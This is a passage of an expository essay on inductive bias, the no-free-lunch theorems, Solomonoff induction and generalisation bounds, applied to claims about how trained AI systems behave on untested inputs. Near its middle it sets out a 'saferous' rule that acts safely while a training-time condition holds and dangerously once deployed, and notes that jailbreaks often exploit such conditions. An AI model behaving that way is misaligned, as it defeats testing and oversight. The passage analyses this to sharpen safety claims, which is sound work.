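# Inductive bias and claims about how learned AI systems generalise

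## Inductive bias, hypothesis classes and generalisation claims

In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever makes a learner end training with one rule rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. A learner is a program that adjusts itself until its outputs match a set of examples, such as labelled photographs or stretches of text paired with the words that come next. Its generalisation is how it behaves on inputs that were not among the examples. The examples alone never determine that behaviour, because any finite set of them fits many rules that give different outputs on other inputs.

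Much of what people want to know about AI systems concerns inputs that nobody has tried. A company whose chatbot refused every dangerous request in a test wants to conclude that it will refuse the next one. Someone who expects the same chatbot to misbehave once it works unsupervised is also predicting how it will behave in untested conditions. Both predictions depend on assumptions about what the chatbot learned in training beyond matching the examples, and these assumptions often go unstated.

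### A learner without bias

In a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner cannot go beyond its data without bias. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

An unbiased learner can store its examples but has no basis for predicting anything about other cases. Four mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, can be labelled in sixteen ways, and an unbiased learner treats all sixteen as possible. Once it has the correct labels for three mushrooms, two labellings remain, and they disagree about the fourth. More mushrooms do not help. With forty mushrooms and thirty correct labels, 1,024 labellings remain, and each unlabelled mushroom is edible in 512 of them and poisonous in the other 512.

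Mitchell later gave a second definition in a textbook, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* paraphrases. On this definition, a learner's bias is the set of assumptions that one must add to the data before the learner's outputs follow logically. For example, one white swan does not entail that the next swan is white unless we add the premise that all swans are the same colour. This definition is more useful for judging claims about AI because it treats a bias as a premise, which can be false. The word "bias" is unfortunate, since it does not mean "prejudice" or "error" here. A bias speeds up learning when it suits the world, and leaves the learner worse off than ignorance would when it does not.

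### Rules out of reach and rules seldom chosen

A learner's hypothesis class, also called its model class, is the set of input-output rules it can produce. For example, a program that fits straight lines can produce any line but no curve, however much data it is given. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that early learning programs could not learn a concept that their fixed language could not describe.

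A soft preference leaves every rule available and makes some of them expensive. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with polynomials. Let the learner use powers of x up to a high order J, so that its rule is f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J, and have training minimise

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

Because γʲ grows with j, the penalty weights each higher power more heavily than the one below it. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, and the penalty leads training to the line. If the data curve, training uses the higher-order terms as much as the fit requires. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, a plain fifteenth-order one and a penalised fifteenth-order one on three toy problems with varying amounts of data, and the penalised version did as well as the others or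 better throughout. A large hypothesis class therefore does not prevent good generalisation if it comes with a suitable preference among its hypotheses.

In image recognition, a convolutional network applies one small filter at every position in a picture, which is meant to guarantee that it treats a cat in the left corner the same as a cat in the right corner. A vision transformer has no such built-in constraint, yet Wilson cites a finding that trained transformers can satisfy this symmetry even more closely than convolutional networks do. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that for large neural networks in general, the hard limits of the hypothesis class matter less than the soft constraints within it.

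In claims about AI, a hard restriction would justify saying that a system cannot behave in some way, whereas a soft preference justifies saying only that a certain kind of training seldom produces that behaviour. Anyone making the weaker claim then has to specify which kind of training and how seldom.

### Priors and description length

A preference can be expressed as a prior, a weighting over the hypothesis class that is fixed before the training data are seen. A hard restriction is the special case in which the excluded hypotheses have zero weight.

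Yudkowsky's example is an urn of ten balls, some red and some white. One observer knows that it holds five of each. A second knows only that somebody picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and used it as the chance of red for every ball. Both give 50% for red on the first draw. Suppose the first three balls drawn are red. For the first observer, two of the seven remaining balls are red, so the chance of another is 2/7. For the second, the three red balls are evidence that the urn is mostly red, and the chance is 4/5. A third observer, who knows that each ball was independently red with probability 1/4, stays at 1/4 whatever is drawn. A prior therefore determines both a learner's initial guess and how the learner updates on evidence, which is why the same three balls lower the first observer's estimate and raise the second's.

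A simplicity bias is a preference for rules that are simple by some stated measure, usually description length. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a rule in a chosen language. A rule's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program for it.

Priors and description lengths are two ways of writing the same thing. Given any prior, one can design a code in which a rule of weight p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so rules with more weight get shorter descriptions. A rule of weight 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one of weight 1/1,024 takes 10. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any prior can therefore pass for a simplicity bias in some language. They use the text of *Hamlet* to show how much the language matters. One can specify the play by writing it all out, by a compressed file if the reader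 has the software to open it, by a one-line download command if the reader has an internet connection, or by the words "Text of Hamlet" if the reader knows the play. The claim that neural networks favour simple rules thus has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure of simplicity. Whether they do favour such rules, by the measures people have computed, is an empirical question.

### Three data points and nineteen numbers

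Ebtekar and colleagues also give an example small enough to work through completely. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19 as hours do on a clock. The task is to infer f(0) from f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11.

Sixteen inputs remain open, and each can take any of nineteen values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. They divide evenly over the answer: exactly 19¹⁵ of them give f(0) = 0, the same number give f(0) = 1, and so on up to 18. (A no-free-lunch theorem generalises this count.) Almost everyone nevertheless guesses the rule

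f₁(x) = x, which gives f₁(0) = 0.

Here is a rival:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19).

At 4, 8 and 11 the product vanishes and f₂ agrees with f₁. At 0 it gives 9.

The rule f₂ belongs to a class as small as the class of straight lines. There are 19² = 361 lines a₁x + a₀, and also 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which include f₂. In both classes, the data at 4 and 8 determine the two free coefficients, and the resulting rule correctly gives 11 at 11. A statistician may first object that f₂ comes from too large a class, since a rule that fits the data has passed a harder test if its class is small. But that objection depends on counting f₂ among all 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials up to the third degree, which are enough to fit almost anything through three points.

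Ebtekar and colleagues admit that the second class may feel like cheating, since its leading terms come from a function built around the data, but they answer that without a prior preference for straight lines the two cases are formally symmetric. A count of the possible classes supports their answer. Fixing the coefficients of x³ and x² in every possible way before looking at any data gives 361 classes of 361 rules each. Exactly 19 of these classes, including the straight lines and the second class, contain a rule that fits the three data points. The 19 rules that fit give 19 different values for f(0), one for each number from 0 to 18. All the classes were fixed before the data were seen and all are the same size, so neither fact is a reason to prefer the straight lines.

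So we cannot use the size of a class to choose between f₁ and f₂. Low polynomial degree does not work as a general principle either, because the function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 after that is easy to describe, but straight lines fit it badly. Ebtekar and colleagues think there is a reason to favour f₁: a program could find it after seeing only the first data point, while nothing would single out f₂ until all three had been seen, because its formula contains all three inputs. That reason is sensible, but it is also an inductive bias towards rules the learner can easily reach from what it already has.

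### Where the bias of a modern system comes from

A neural network is a large set of numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error on the examples. Each part of this procedure can affect which rule the network learns when several fit the examples.

The most familiar source of inductive bias is architecture, meaning how a network's layers connect, as in the convolutional filter. The initialisation (the random starting weights) and the optimiser (the method for updating them) are less visible sources. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and varied the scale of the initial weights while keeping the rest of each training recipe fixed. With plain stochastic gradient descent,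 which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, the network exceeded 99.5% accuracy on the training pictures at every scale, but its accuracy on new pictures fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data left this gap essentially unchanged.

With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap shrank to 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned version of gradient descent removed it while reaching 94.2%. The researchers produced the large gap with a deliberately slow setting, chosen as a diagnostic, so it is not an estimate of what happens in commercial training. The result does show that models can fit the same data with very different rules, and that inductive bias depends on the whole training setup rather than any single part of it.

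In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimiser deserves as much attention as the architecture in the study of inductive bias. In one experiment, they taught small networks to recognise handwritten digits two classes at a time. All the networks lost accuracy on earlier pairs as they learned later ones, but the loss was much sharper with Adam than with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changes in one weight affect the others.

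The training objective, the quantity that training reduces, also belongs on the list. Futrell and Mahowald describe networks that learned to turn statements into questions using a shortcut based on word order. Networks trained on the same dataset with a different objective learned the rule based on sentence structure.

Pretraining, the first, broad stage of a model's training, is another source of inductive bias. For a language model, it means predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller and narrower dataset. The pretraining data serves as evidence during pretraining but acts as a bias during fine-tuning, because it determines which rules the model can most easily learn from the new examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, offer a toy puzzle. Told that the string "1,2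 -> 3" is valid, one learner may propose "3,4 -> 5", which continues along the number line, and another "3,4 -> 3", which reuses characters it has seen. They conclude that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. If they are right, results from small networks trained from scratch, including the CIFAR-10 figures, do not carry over to a pretrained language model without further argument.

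### The parts of a generalisation claim

A generalisation claim is a statement that a system which behaved in a certain way on tested inputs will behave in a stated way on a stated set of other inputs. It has four parts: the system or training procedure, the observed behaviour, the other inputs, and the assumption that links the observed behaviour to those inputs. People usually describe the observed behaviour in detail and leave out the assumption.

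Suppose that a firm trains a spam filter on its own past e-mail and tests it on 1,000 messages held back at random from the same archive. The filter sorts 980 correctly. Suppose also that nearly all the spam in the archive was badly spelled and almost none of the genuine mail was. A rule that flags bad spelling would get that score, but so would a rule that flags attempts to get money or passwords under a false pretext. The same score can therefore be used to support quite different claims.

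| What the claim is about | Inputs it extends to | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This filter | More mail like that in the archive | New messages come from the same source as the test messages |
| This filter | Fraud in flawless prose | Training led to the rule about pretexts, not the one about spelling |
| Any filter trained by the same recipe | Fraud in flawless prose | The recipe leads to that rule whatever the random start |
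| This filter | Mail from fraudsters who study which messages get through | The rule has no gaps that a determined sender can find |

Supporting the first claim requires almost no assumptions about inductive bias. A good bias may explain why the filter scored 98%, but the test measured the result directly, and ordinary sampling theory puts the margin of error at about one percentage point. However, the score is an average, so it gives little evidence of how the filter handles a kind of message that appears once in a million.

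The test does not help with the second claim, because both rules passed it. That claim depends on which rule this training was likely to produce. The third claim needs still more evidence, since a new random start might change which rule the model learns. Researchers use the term underspecification when one training procedure yields models that score alike on the usual test but differ elsewhere. Changing the training procedure can have the same effect. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), on forecasting financial series, describes test losses that are statistically indistinguishable even though the choice of optimiser determines which function is learned.

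### In distribution and out of distribution

The first row of the table is an in-distribution claim, about new inputs from the same source as the training or test inputs. The other rows are out-of-distribution claims, about inputs from a different source. Accuracy is often lower out of distribution. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) cites WILDS, a benchmark built from real-world changes of setting, on which models scored substantially lower outside the domain they were trained in.

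Whether a claim is in-distribution depends on what somebody has sampled. If the firm collects a few hundred well-spelled frauds and runs the filter on them, the second claim becomes an in-distribution claim about frauds of that sort, and a measurement replaces the assumption about spelling. This is the easiest way to remove a doubtful assumption when it is possible, but it can't be done for situations that do not exist yet.

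It is also hard to tell which inputs are out of distribution for a large language model, since few people can say what its pretraining text left out. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then adding errors to the test stories, so that the change is known to be new to the model. Nobody can do this with a model trained on much of the internet, so a high score on questions that seem new to the examiner may be an in-distribution result. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals or the form of the interaction change.

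## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Every generalisation claim needs an assumption that links tested inputs to untested ones. The usual proof of this is a family of results called the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the best-known version for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in 1996. The core of the proof takes a few lines. Most of the debate since then has been about how to interpret it, and whether one learning method can still be called better than another.

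### The counting argument

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct outputs for m of the inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues state the theorem in two parts. First, exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Second, at any unseen input, each of the k possible outputs comes from exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions.

To prove it, write a function as a list of n outputs, one for each input. The data fix m entries and leave n − m free, with k options each, so k^(n−m) lists fit. Now pick an unseen input and a value y, and count the lists that have y at that input. This fixes one more entry and leaves n − m − 1 free, whatever y is. The count is therefore k^(n−m−1) for every y. (The earlier puzzle with the numbers from 0 to 18 is the case n = k = 19 and m = 3.)

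If all the functions that fit the training data are equally likely, any prediction at an unseen input is right with probability 1/k, where k is the number of possible outputs. This holds however the learner arrived at the prediction, even if its rule doesn't fit the training data.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This is because, for any given method, each pattern of hits and misses occurs in exactly one history. The first prediction and whether it was right determine what the first bowl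 was like, which determines the second prediction, and so on. Someone who expects today's bowl to be like yesterday's therefore has the same overall record across the eight histories as someone who expects the opposite.

Wolpert's own version is more general. It allows a noisy link between inputs and labels, and it measures a learner's error only on inputs outside the training set. With two labels and a uniform average over all possible situations, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2.

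The theorems also apply to methods for choosing between algorithms. Cross-validation tests candidate algorithms on data held back from their training and picks the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that the two methods perform equally well on average over all possible functions. He admits that it is hard to produce a function on which anti-cross-validation does better, and that no scientist would use it.

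Held-back data do not help a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit its training data. Suppose there are two labels, and the learner draws such functions until one also gets ten held-back examples right. This takes 1,024 draws on average, and the chosen function is still no better than chance on the next input.

### What the equal weighting assumes

Nobody disputes the counting, but it implies that all algorithms are equally good only if we give every function equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to do that. Under equal weighting, the unseen labels are independent coin flips, so no number of examples has any bearing on the next one, and it is not very interesting that all learning algorithms do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an earlier critique that called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

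In 1996 Wolpert defended the equal weighting as the average case, because as many of the possible weightings of the functions favour algorithm A as favour algorithm B. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument has the same problem one level up, since it weights all the weightings equally. By 2020 Wolpert described the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and he denied that the theorems are an argument for it. I think the important point for what follows is one he still held: an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it meets, and knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not tell anyone which algorithm will do well on them.

 

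A weaker statement needs no weighting. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly while another such algorithm does well. To prove this, choose a true function that disagrees with the first algorithm's answers on the unseen inputs, and let the second algorithm output that function whatever data it gets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this as the valid lesson of the theorems. Every purely data-driven learner has an inductive bias that makes it fail on some problems that another learner could solve.

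The theorems are consistent with the earlier spam-filter example, in which a score of 98% on held-back messages supported a claim about the rest of the archive with hardly any assumption about bias. If the firm fixes one filter in advance and draws the test messages at random, few draws will give a misleading score, whatever the true labels are. Equal weighting gives a forecast of 50% on the remaining messages only because it treats the 98% as a fluke. Wolpert's objection, part of an old dispute between schools of statistics, is that such guarantees hold the true function fixed and average over possible datasets, whereas the firm has one dataset and does not know the function.

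### Why past problems do not settle the matter

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning from experience which biases work. Engineers learn this way when they train many networks and keep the recipes that generalised well, so appealing to their experience does not answer the theorems.

Suppose there are N problems, the answer to each is a function from n inputs to k outputs, and we have seen the first m answers. There are k^n possible functions, so we can number them and treat the whole series of answers as a single function from a problem's position to the number of its answer. The counting theorem then applies. For any given function, exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of the series that fit the answers seen so far have that function as the next answer. If each problem has two inputs and two labels, there are four possible functions. After nine problems with the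 same function as the answer, there are four possible series of ten answers, each ending with a different function.

The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes one function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures receive an input, and only those that give the right output survive. If all functions are equally common at the start, then after three days of selection only 1 in 19 of the remaining creatures survives a fourth day with a new input, which is no better than chance. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if the starting population was already weighted towards them. They think the real starting population was, because molecules form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones.

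A record of success can still support a bias, but only if we assume that later problems resemble earlier ones in some particular respect. For example, a developer might argue that a training recipe will produce a well-behaved model because it did so for the last five models. This argument relies on such an assumption, and the developer should be able to say what the resemblance is.

### Justification relative to a model

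Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that the theorems misdescribe most standard algorithms. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as taking only data and returning a rule. Many standard methods also take a model, a hypothesis class that the user chooses and states. The bias is in the model, and we can ask whether the algorithm does as well as possible given that model.

Suppose each bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes eight kinds of bowl. The model is that a single feature decides whether a bowl is tasty, which allows six rules, two for each feature. Suppose we taste three bowls: one hot, bright and smelly, one hot, dull and odourless, and one cold, bright and odourless. Each rule labels these three bowls differently, so the results identify the true rule if the model is correct. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors will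 then be right about all five remaining kinds of bowl, while a learner that picks the rule with the most errors will choose the opposite of the true rule and be wrong about all five. Averaged over all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds, both learners still score 50% on the five untasted kinds.

So minimising error is better than maximising it in a meaningful sense, which the theorems do not undermine. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this justification is conditional on the model being true. If smell matters only in hot bowls, the model is false and the guarantee no longer holds.

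This reply works best when someone has chosen a narrow model and can defend it, and it helps less with large neural networks. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, such networks can approximate arbitrary functions, so naming the network's hypothesis class rules out very little. The bias that matters comes from the training procedure and the pretraining data, and nobody has written that bias down as a model that a critic could examine.

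### The compressibility of real data

In 2024 Micah Goldblum and co-authors replied that broad generalisation comes from "low-complexity structure shared by real-world datasets and machine learning models" (quoted by Ebtekar and colleagues). If real data are mostly compressible and networks prefer compressible rules, one bias can work for many different tasks.

A counting argument supports the reply. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 bits and 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 inputs yes or no, so fewer than one labelling in 1,024 has a description shorter than 90 bits. If the labels in real datasets were coin flips, we could hardly ever compress them by more than ten bits. Where we can compress them much further, weighting all labellings equally is a very poor description of the source.

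But rejecting the equal weighting is not enough to support the reply. Ebtekar and colleagues say they do not disagree with Goldblum and co-authors, but they ask what the complexity is relative to and why we should expect it to stay low. The evidence for compressibility comes from past datasets, so the argument about past problems applies to it. Two short rules can also fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. That real data are compressible seems a reasonable and probably true premise, but it is too general to establish what a particular system will do on a particular kind of new input.

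### A prior over all programs

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a more ambitious reply based on Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method makes predictions by combining every possible program, giving more weight to shorter ones. Its appeal is a guarantee that holds for any data.

The guarantee concerns predictors that read a sequence of bits and give a probability for each next bit. They are scored by log loss, which is log₂(1/p) when the predictor gave probability p to the bit that came next. The loss is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and ten bits if p was 1/1,024. If ν(x) is the product of the probabilities that a predictor ν gave to the bits of a sequence x, its total loss on x is log₂(1/ν(x)).

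Now take a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, and so on, usually called experts, and give each a positive weight wᵢ so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture of them is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

In use, the mixture predicts with a weighted average of the experts, and the experts that have predicted well so far gain influence. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every expert i. Therefore

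loss of ξ − loss of νᵢ = log₂(νᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ).

Suppose we weight each expert by 2 to the power of minus its code length. (The weights add up to at most 1 if no code is the beginning of another.) An expert with a 30-bit code then has weight 2⁻³⁰, so the mixture's total loss is at most 30 bits more than the expert's, however long the sequence is. If the expert gives probability 0.9 to every bit that occurs, it loses about 152 bits over 1,000 predictions. The mixture loses at most about 182, and coin-flipping loses 1,000. The mixture is certain to be ahead of coin-flipping from the 36th prediction on.

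This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the bound compares the mixture with its experts and does not guarantee that any of them is good. On a sequence of real coin flips, all the experts do badly. Wolpert had complained that earlier work in this tradition simply assumes a prior in favour of short programs. That complaint is fair against anyone who claims that the method will predict accurately, but it does not affect the inequality above, which holds for every sequence.

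### Short in which language?

The standard objection to Solomonoff induction, as in the *Hamlet* example, is that an expert's length depends on the language used to describe it. An expert that takes 30 bits in one language may take 30,000 in another. The bound is correct in both, but in the second it is useless until the data run to many thousands of bits. Translating between languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large compared with a short dataset.

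Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up the search for a neutral language. They measure program length from an "information vantage point", meaning everything that the people making the prediction can already access, including programming languages, software libraries and stored data. A program that needs an unusual language can fetch an interpreter for it by including a short address. They prove that, up to a small constant, a rival predictor can beat the resulting predictor only by as many bits as the rival's code contains about the data beyond what was already available. A program containing next year's sports results would easily beat it, but nobody can write that program now. A further theorem shows that a short program that generates rivals, even with the help of random numbers, can on average supply only about as many bits of such information as the program is long.

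This is a good answer to the charge that the choice of language is arbitrary, but it also changes what the method guarantees. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the predictor will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative would have been much better. Two teams with different software and data would have different vantage points, and could be equally justified in making different predictions about a new input.

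No computer can run the method exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output. The guarantee also depends on log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If the method must instead answer 0 or 1 and is scored by its number of mistakes, an adversary can make each bit the opposite of the method's answer. The method is then wrong every time, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.

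The guarantee limits only the total loss, which matters for safety because a predictor may lose all of its 30 bits on a single occasion, by giving a chance of about one in a billion to something that then happens. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence with a long run of zeros and then a one. As the run gets longer, the probability that the method gives to a one falls towards zero. The bound still holds when the one appears, since no simple rival predicted when the change would come, but anyone who had relied on the next bit being zero would have had no warning.

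### Two functions that agree wherever there are data

Out-of-distribution inputs pose a separate problem, which remains even if we reject the equal weighting completely. Suppose two functions agree on every input in the range that the training data come from, but differ by an amount d at some input outside it. Training data from the two functions look exactly the same, so a learner gives the same answer at that input in both cases, and the answer must be off by at least d/2 for one of them.

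Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, extend this to functions that agree only approximately, with noisy data. Let ε be the typical gap between the two functions within the training range (the root of the mean squared difference), σ the standard deviation of the noise, and n the number of data points. Consider any method for deciding which function produced the data. Its chance of being right, in whichever of the two cases is worse for it, is at most

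Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The proof starts from the fact that the worse case cannot be better than the average of the two. Once the inputs are given, the outputs are one of two known lists of numbers plus Gaussian noise, and statisticians have long known the best possible test for that problem. Its success rate depends only on the distance between the lists compared with the noise. Averaging over the possible inputs then gives the formula.

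With 200 data points, noise of 0.5 and a gap of 0.071, the limit is about 84%. More data from the same range raise the limit, and it is close to 100% once n is much larger than σ²/ε². If the functions agree exactly on that range, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% however many data points are added. Cross-validation is subject to the same limit because it uses only data from inside the range.

Aguilar and colleagues' main example is the sine function and the ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it near zero. The typical gap between the two is 0.0016 from −π to π and about 230 from π to 3π. They trained a small network on noiseless values of the sine from the first range. Its average error was 0.3% of the function's average size in that range and 155.9% in the second. When they trained the same kind of network on values of the polynomial instead, its error relative to the sine in the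 second range was almost the same, 154.3%, and it did not follow the polynomial there either. An identical network given sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges.

Aguilar and colleagues also used cross-validation to choose among four ways of representing the input, with the sine as the true function. This led to the correct choice in 244 of 300 attempts and to a polynomial in the other 56. Choosing with data from just beyond the training range gave the correct result all 300 times. As they acknowledge, the data in both experiments were good enough that the formula sets no real limit. The failures therefore illustrate how training and selection behave when two functions are nearly alike, but do not test the theorem.

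### Why this is not a corollary of no free lunch

The no-free-lunch argument requires the full set of possible functions, or at least a very rich one, because the unseen outputs must be free to vary. If we assume that the true function is smooth, the outputs at nearby inputs constrain each other and the argument fails. The two-function result requires only two functions, and both can be as smooth as we like, as the sine and the polynomial are. Aguilar and colleagues show this difference by comparing what removes each obstacle.

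| Step | No free lunch | Two-function result |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the true function is smooth or otherwise regular | No longer applies | Still applies if both functions are regular |
| Collect data from just beyond the old range | Still applies | No longer applies to functions that differ clearly there |

The result holds for every hypothesis class that contains both functions. A smaller class helps only if it excludes one of them, and the training data cannot reliably determine which one to exclude. Collecting data from a wider range of inputs settles the choice between those two functions, but other pairs agree over the wider range and differ beyond it.

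The bound shows that no learner can use the data alone to be reliable whichever of the two functions is true. It does not show that the two functions are equally plausible. A learner that always answers "sine" is right whenever the true function is a sine, and this is an excellent policy if most functions in the world are sines.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example of such a pair, adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It works with any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once the system is in use. A response is "saferous" if it is safe and the condition holds, or if it is dangerous and the condition does not hold. Every safe response in the training data is therefore also saferous, so the data fit both rules equally well. We may still think the safe rule is far more likely. If describing the condition takes 20 extra bits, for example, a prior based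 on description length gives the saferous rule about a millionth of the weight of the safe one. But more training data of the same kind will never change that ratio, and in a language with a short word for the condition, the saferous rule would get much more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing a condition of this kind.

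## What generalisation bounds guarantee

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a rule's error on new inputs can exceed its error on the training inputs, when both sets of inputs come from the same source. The limit depends on a class of rules or a prior chosen in advance. The no-free-lunch theorems allow this kind of guarantee, though they rule out a guarantee that a learner will find a good rule whatever the problem.

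### From a prior to a guarantee

A rule's training error is its error rate on the training examples, and its true error is its error rate over everything the same source could produce. If someone chooses a single rule before seeing any data and then collects n independent examples, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages.

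Training spoils this argument because the learner picks its rule after looking at the examples. If 1,024 rules each guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, and a learner that goes by training error will choose that one. The solution is to give every rule its own margin and make sure that the chances of failure add up to something small. Wilson gives the short proof. Let P(h) be the prior weight of rule h, with weights that add up to at most 1, and let δ be the chance of failure we are willing to accept. Choose the margin t(h) so that

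e^(−2n t(h)²) = P(h) δ.

The chance that rule h breaks its margin is then at most P(h)δ. The chance that any rule at all does so is at most the sum of these, which is at most δ. Solving for t(h) gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

This holds for every rule in the class at once, and therefore for whichever rule training produced.

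A rule with a 1,000-bit description has P(h) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 693. With δ = 0.05, the other term adds only 3. The margin is about 0.19 for 10,000 examples and about 0.019 for a million. If the rule got 2% of its training examples wrong, its true error is at most 21% in the first case and 3.9% in the second. Making the bound nearly certain, with δ at one in a million, raises the first margin only from 0.187 to 0.188.

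The proof does not require the prior to be right, so the guarantee holds whatever the inductive bias. Wilson stresses that the prior need not contain the true rule or match the learner's own preferences. A poor prior gives the learned rule little weight, which makes the margin wide. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the learner finds a rule that fits the data and had a fair amount of weight beforehand. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, we can provably prevent overfitting (a true error far above the training error) or underfitting (a poor fit to the training data), but not both.

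Held-back examples, as in the spam-filter case, are a better way to estimate a finished model's error rate than bounds based on training data. Ten thousand held-back examples give a margin of 0.012 for any rule, however complicated. Bounds based on training data are interesting mainly because they might explain why training leads to rules that generalise.

### A prior chosen too late

The prior must not depend on the training data, because otherwise the bound can fail. Suppose the labels are coin flips and no input ever appears twice. A learner memorises the labels of its 10,000 training examples and answers "no" to every other input. Its training error is zero and its true error is 50%. If we then choose a prior that gives this rule a weight of 1, the formula limits its true error to 1.2%. This bound is false for practically every dataset, although the theorem allows it to fail at most one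 time in twenty.

The proof fails at the step that adds up the weights. Each possible dataset leads us to give weight 1 to a different rule, so the weights of all the rules we might have favoured add up to far more than 1, and so do the chances of failure. A prior fixed in advance has to share its weight among rules for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so each rule gets about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at best. The margin is then 0.59, which is worse than the 50% error of guessing. It stays at 0.59 for any number of examples, because the rule's description grows as fast as the data.

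Ebtekar and colleagues mention that many students new to learning theory make a version of this mistake by picking the class that contains only the rule they have just learned. A less obvious version is to try many schemes for describing the rule and report the shortest description. That is legitimate if the description also specifies which scheme was used. Specifying one of 1,024 schemes adds ten bits.

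### One margin for a whole class

If the prior gives equal weight to each of N rules, they all get the same margin, with ln N in place of ln(1/P(h)). This is the simplest case of uniform convergence. A class of rules has this property if, given enough data from any source, training error and true error are very probably close for all its rules at once. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes uniform convergence as "what you see is what you get".

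For infinite classes, the usual measure of size in yes-or-no problems is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of three. A class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the margin shrinks as the dimension falls. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to the VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

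This theory gives tighter guarantees for smaller classes, whatever rules they contain, so it cannot be used to choose between the two classes of 361 rules in the first section. The same holds for yes-or-no problems. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if we take any class of yes-or-no rules and reverse every rule's answer on the same arbitrary set of inputs, the VC dimension does not change, even though the new rules may be bizarre.

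### How deep learning strained the theory

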